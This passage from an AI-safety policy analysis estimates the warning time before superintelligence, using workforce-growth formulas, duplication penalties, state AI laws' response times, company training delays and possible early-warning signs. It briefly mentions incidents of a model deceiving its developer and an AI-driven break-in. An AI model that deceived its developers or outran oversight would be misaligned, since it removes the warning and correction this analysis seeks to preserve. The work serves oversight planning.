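The question about language models will probably be answered first. Byrnes's test of human-level AI is whether it can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, which he doubts language models will ever do. If they do, superintelligence may come from the existing paradigm, and his scenario would matter much less. If their progress stalls first, more researchers will look for alternatives, and the other rows of the table will matter more.

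Researchers can already run small versions of two of the other tests. They could train experimental brain-inspired systems at several sizes, with and without human text, and see how fast each version improves. They would learn little from poor results, because Byrnes expects the right algorithm to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. Strong results would be more informative, but publishing them could show other groups what to build.

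## Estimating warning time from the speed of follow-on work

The number of months needed for Byrnes's 30 person-years of remaining research, or for the millions he attributes to AI 2027, depends on how many people do the work and how fast others join them. A short formula gives a rough answer, meant as an illustration and not a forecast.

### From person-years to calendar time

Governments and companies use up part of the warning time in responding, so

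warning time = arrival date − date of the first credible sign

usable margin = warning time − time needed to respond

If a capability arrives 20 months after the first sign and a government needs 12 months to act, the usable margin is 8 months. A negative margin means the response comes too late.

To estimate the arrival date, let *L* be the remaining work in person-years, *N*₀ the number of researchers at the start, and *r* the yearly growth rate of the workforce. After *t* years there are *N*₀e^(*rt*) researchers, and together they have done *N*₀(e^(*rt*) − 1)/*r* person-years of work. Setting this equal to *L* and solving for *t* gives

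*t* = ln(1 + *rL*/*N*₀) / *r*

If a field starts with ten researchers and grows at a rate of 0.43 per year, the figure the contagion model implies for early nanotube research, it would complete Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in about 1.9 years. A million person-years would take about 25 years. The second task is 33,000 times as large but takes only 13 times as long because the workforce keeps growing. The workforce would reach about 430,000 by the end, which is hard to believe for a single line of research, so human researchers alone would probably need more than 25 years.

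The growth rate matters much more for a big task than for a small one. Every case in the table starts with ten researchers. The rate of 1.49 comes from the earlier calculation for a nanotube field with much faster learning and twice as much contact between researchers.

| Growth rate, *r* | 30 person-years | 1,000 person-years | 1,000,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody joins) | 3 years | 100 years | 100,000 years |
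| 0.43 | 1.9 years | 8.8 years | 25 years |
| 1.49 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years | 8 years |

When a growing workforce completes a large task, it does most of the work near the end. At a growth rate of 0.43, researchers do half of the million person-years in the last 1.6 years. Someone who waited until half the work was done before raising the alarm would give less warning than in the 30-person-year case.

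AI 2027 predicts far less than 25 years because its automated researchers do most of the research. For a fixed number of human researchers working without AI, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives medians of 4 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (with a 15 percent chance that this step takes no time), 19 years for the next step and 95 for the last. These add up to 118 years, although a sum of medians is only a rough guide. About 8,500 researchers would be needed to put in a million person-years over that period, so Byrnes's figure fits a whole field better than a single company. A tenfold error in *L* would change the 25-year estimate by only about five years.

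The forecasters' uncertainty is far larger than tenfold. Their 80 percent range for the last step alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Byrnes's range also includes zero. In that case there is no follow-on work to wait for, and the formula gives a warning time of zero.

### When a thousand researchers switch at once

The formula assumes that newcomers arrive gradually. But a company that sees a striking result could assign 1,000 people to it in a week, and AI agents even faster. If 1,000 researchers each contribute fully, they finish 30 person-years of work in 0.03 years, or 11 days.

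This is surely too fast for people, because many of the 1,000 would try the same ideas and others would have to wait for colleagues to finish. To allow for this parallel penalty, suppose that *N* researchers do the work of *N*^λ people. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of headcount, so 1,000 researchers do the work of about 32 and need 11 months.

Good evidence for the true value of λ is hard to find. Bettencourt and colleagues found exponents relating papers to authors that range from 0.78 for prions to above 1.3 for nanotubes, but these are probably too high because they measure papers rather than progress. The model by Nunn and colleagues, in which most researchers in a large community spend their time catching up, gives some theoretical support for the square-root value.

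AI 2027's forecast contains another estimate, though only indirectly. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that a company can run as 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the best of them. That is 900 times as much labour, yet they expect software to improve only 25 times as fast. The implied exponent is

λ = ln 25 / ln 900 ≈ 0.47

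The figure of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations, so it is informed opinion, not a measurement. It is also for a fixed supply of chips, so some of the penalty comes from agents waiting for computing power. That wait would matter less for a method that runs on a few chips.

| Basis for the exponent | λ | 1,000 researchers do the work of | Time for 30 person-years |
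|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1,000 | 11 days |
| Papers on prions | 0.78 | 219 | 50 days |
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 32 | 11 months |
| AI 2027 forecast | 0.47 | 26 | 14 months |

These times assume that *L* counts work by people working alone. Byrnes may have had a small team in mind, whose 30 person-years already include some duplication. If ten people working together count as ten, then under the square-root rule 1,000 people count as 100 and finish in under four months. For the growing team of ten, the same rule gives 5.2 years if *L* counts lone researchers and 2.3 years if it counts a ten-person team. The penalty for duplication, which nobody has measured well, can therefore change the estimate by more than any plausible error in the growth rate.

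### Experiments that must run in sequence

Some experiments can't start until researchers have seen the results of the previous ones. If *k* experiments must follow each other and each takes τ years, then

time to finish ≥ the larger of (working time) and (*k* × τ)

Adding researchers reduces the working time but not *k* × τ. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which each team at an AI company completes one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. If a new method needed 30 of these weekly runs in sequence, it would take at least 30 weeks, and the 11-day estimate would be irrelevant.

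If each training run took two weeks, as Byrnes roughly expects, ten runs in sequence would take 20 weeks. He doesn't rule out that a single run would be enough, which would lower the minimum to two weeks. The estimate depends most on the number of runs, which researchers can't know until they have the method.

### What a jump is worth in years

So far the estimates have concerned steady work after a breakthrough. A breakthrough can also reduce the warning by itself, if it raises performance a long way in one step. When capability doubles every *d* years, a jump by a factor of *J* is worth

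years of progress = log₂(*J*) × *d*

METR estimates that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 32-fold jump is five doublings, or 1.5 years of progress. It would take public models from 27-hour tasks to 864-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work. This jump is tiny by AI Impacts' usual standard, by which a "large" jump is worth 100 years of progress. No AI system could ever make a "large" jump on this measure, because it would have to multiply task length by about 10¹⁰⁰.

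A jump's size in years also changes whenever forecasters revise the trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5, because progress had been faster than they expected. The same 32-fold jump equalled 2.3 years of progress by Kokotajlo's old estimate, but only 1.7 by his new one.

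For warning time, it makes more sense to compare a jump with how long people need to respond. Someone who trusted the trend would have expected 864-hour tasks in 18 months, and the jump removes all 18 months at once. Even people who expected to have ample time to respond could then have too little.

The size of a jump in years also depends on the rate of progress used to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, occur in each calendar year. If a field already moves at twice its old pace, a jump worth 1.5 years at the current rate is worth three years at the old one. The jump still removes 1.5 years of warning, because the current rate determines when the capability would otherwise have arrived.

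### How fast governments have acted

California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and the histories of those laws give a rough idea of how long governments take to act. A California senator proposed that state's bill on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, almost nine months later (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after the proposal (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

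This was California's second attempt. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice, which they delivered in June 2025. The state took nearly two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to enact a much narrower law.

New York took about as long, with 22 months between the RAISE Act's introduction and its effective date. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December and signed the final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

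The next table subtracts these times from the worked cases. Its assumptions are optimistic: the first credible sign appears on the day the follow-on work begins, and legislators introduce a bill the same day.

| Case | Time to superintelligence | Margin with a 12-month response (SB 53) | Margin with a 22-month response (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers, growing; *L* = 1,000,000 | 25 years | 24 years | 23 years |
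| Ten researchers, growing; *L* = 30 | 23 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 researchers, square-root rule; *L* = 30 | 11 months | About zero | −11 months |
| 1,000 researchers, no penalty; *L* = 30 | 11 days | −11 months | −22 months |

If the sign came eight months late, as with the first cuprate paper, the 11-month margin in the second row would shrink to three months, and the one-month margin would become a seven-month shortfall.

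The laws also do much less than a government would need to do in an emergency. They mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report risks, and neither limits how fast a company may improve its models. A law that did would probably meet more opposition and take longer to pass.

### What the new laws would report

Once a law is in force, the response can be much faster. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate allows 72 hours from when a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has happened. Both states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

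In the 11-day case, a company that used all of California's 15 days would file its report after the superintelligence existed. But it might have nothing to report, because a breakthrough in capability isn't an incident under either law. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

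Large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are more useful as early warning, since a company may use a model for research long before releasing it, but three months is a large part of an 11-month warning. The summaries are also confidential, so other governments and outside researchers may never see them.

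Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is 5,000 times Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system. The duty to send summaries applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities, where a brain-like system might well originate. The California legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller companies may pose serious risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

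### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can act faster than legislatures. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an AI-driven break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident to prompt it. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The action came less than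 three months after the public call, compared with 12 to 22 months for the state laws.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. It is small because Anthropic postponed only one training run, while its researchers and their AI systems went on looking for better methods.

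A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Even if the delay barely changed the company's schedule, the time could help security, since the company could do the planned work before it had a more dangerous model to protect.

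Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that may do more. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a similar speed limit, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule acts directly on the feedback loop and applies again with every new model.

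| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |

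*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the two figures for superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model. The others come from Lifland. The waits cause fairly little delay because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The real figure would probably be higher, since each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case.

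All of these estimates depend on one model of takeoff and on companies following the rule. Even if they hold, the 126 days gained by a 60-day wait would cover less than half the time SB 53 took from proposal to signature. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that a drastic slowdown may be necessary within six to 12 months, and that most people who work on AI safety without a technical background are pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He recommends persuading the companies directly, or asking California for a law or an executive order. SB 53's history suggests that a new law could just about meet the 12-month deadline but not the six-month one, so an executive order looks more realistic than a law.

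### Signs that could start the clock earlier

A government can gain warning time without slowing anyone down if it notices the danger sooner. Several signs might help, but each misses some cases.

| Sign | When it could start the clock | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| New papers and a surge of authors | When researchers publish the method | Secret work, and early results too weak to attract anyone |
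| Researchers who stop publishing | Soon after a project becomes secret | People who never published, or who changed jobs for other reasons |
| Tests of unusual methods at several sizes | Before anyone tries the method at scale | Methods that look poor until they are nearly finished |
| Monitoring of large data centres | When a large training run begins | A system that needs only ten chips |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | While the results are still secret | Companies and universities that don't admit them |
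| Quarterly risk summaries | Within about three months of an assessment | Small developers and models below the legal threshold |
| Incident reports | Within days of an incident | A breakthrough that has not yet caused one |

Public papers would be the most important source of warning if the next paradigm comes from outside the large companies. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that progress towards it depends on researchers who experiment with small models and post their results online. He thinks a government is very unlikely to regulate this. It might not even recognize the risk, because some of these researchers say, and he thinks mostly believe, that their work makes AI more robust, controllable or interpretable. A monitor who searched for alarming claims would miss their papers.

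Evaluators inside companies can see much more, but their work takes time. When METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, some of the acceleration it had found at Anthropic may have been a year old. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Most of the delay in this case came before publication, and regular measurements inside the companies could shorten it by months.
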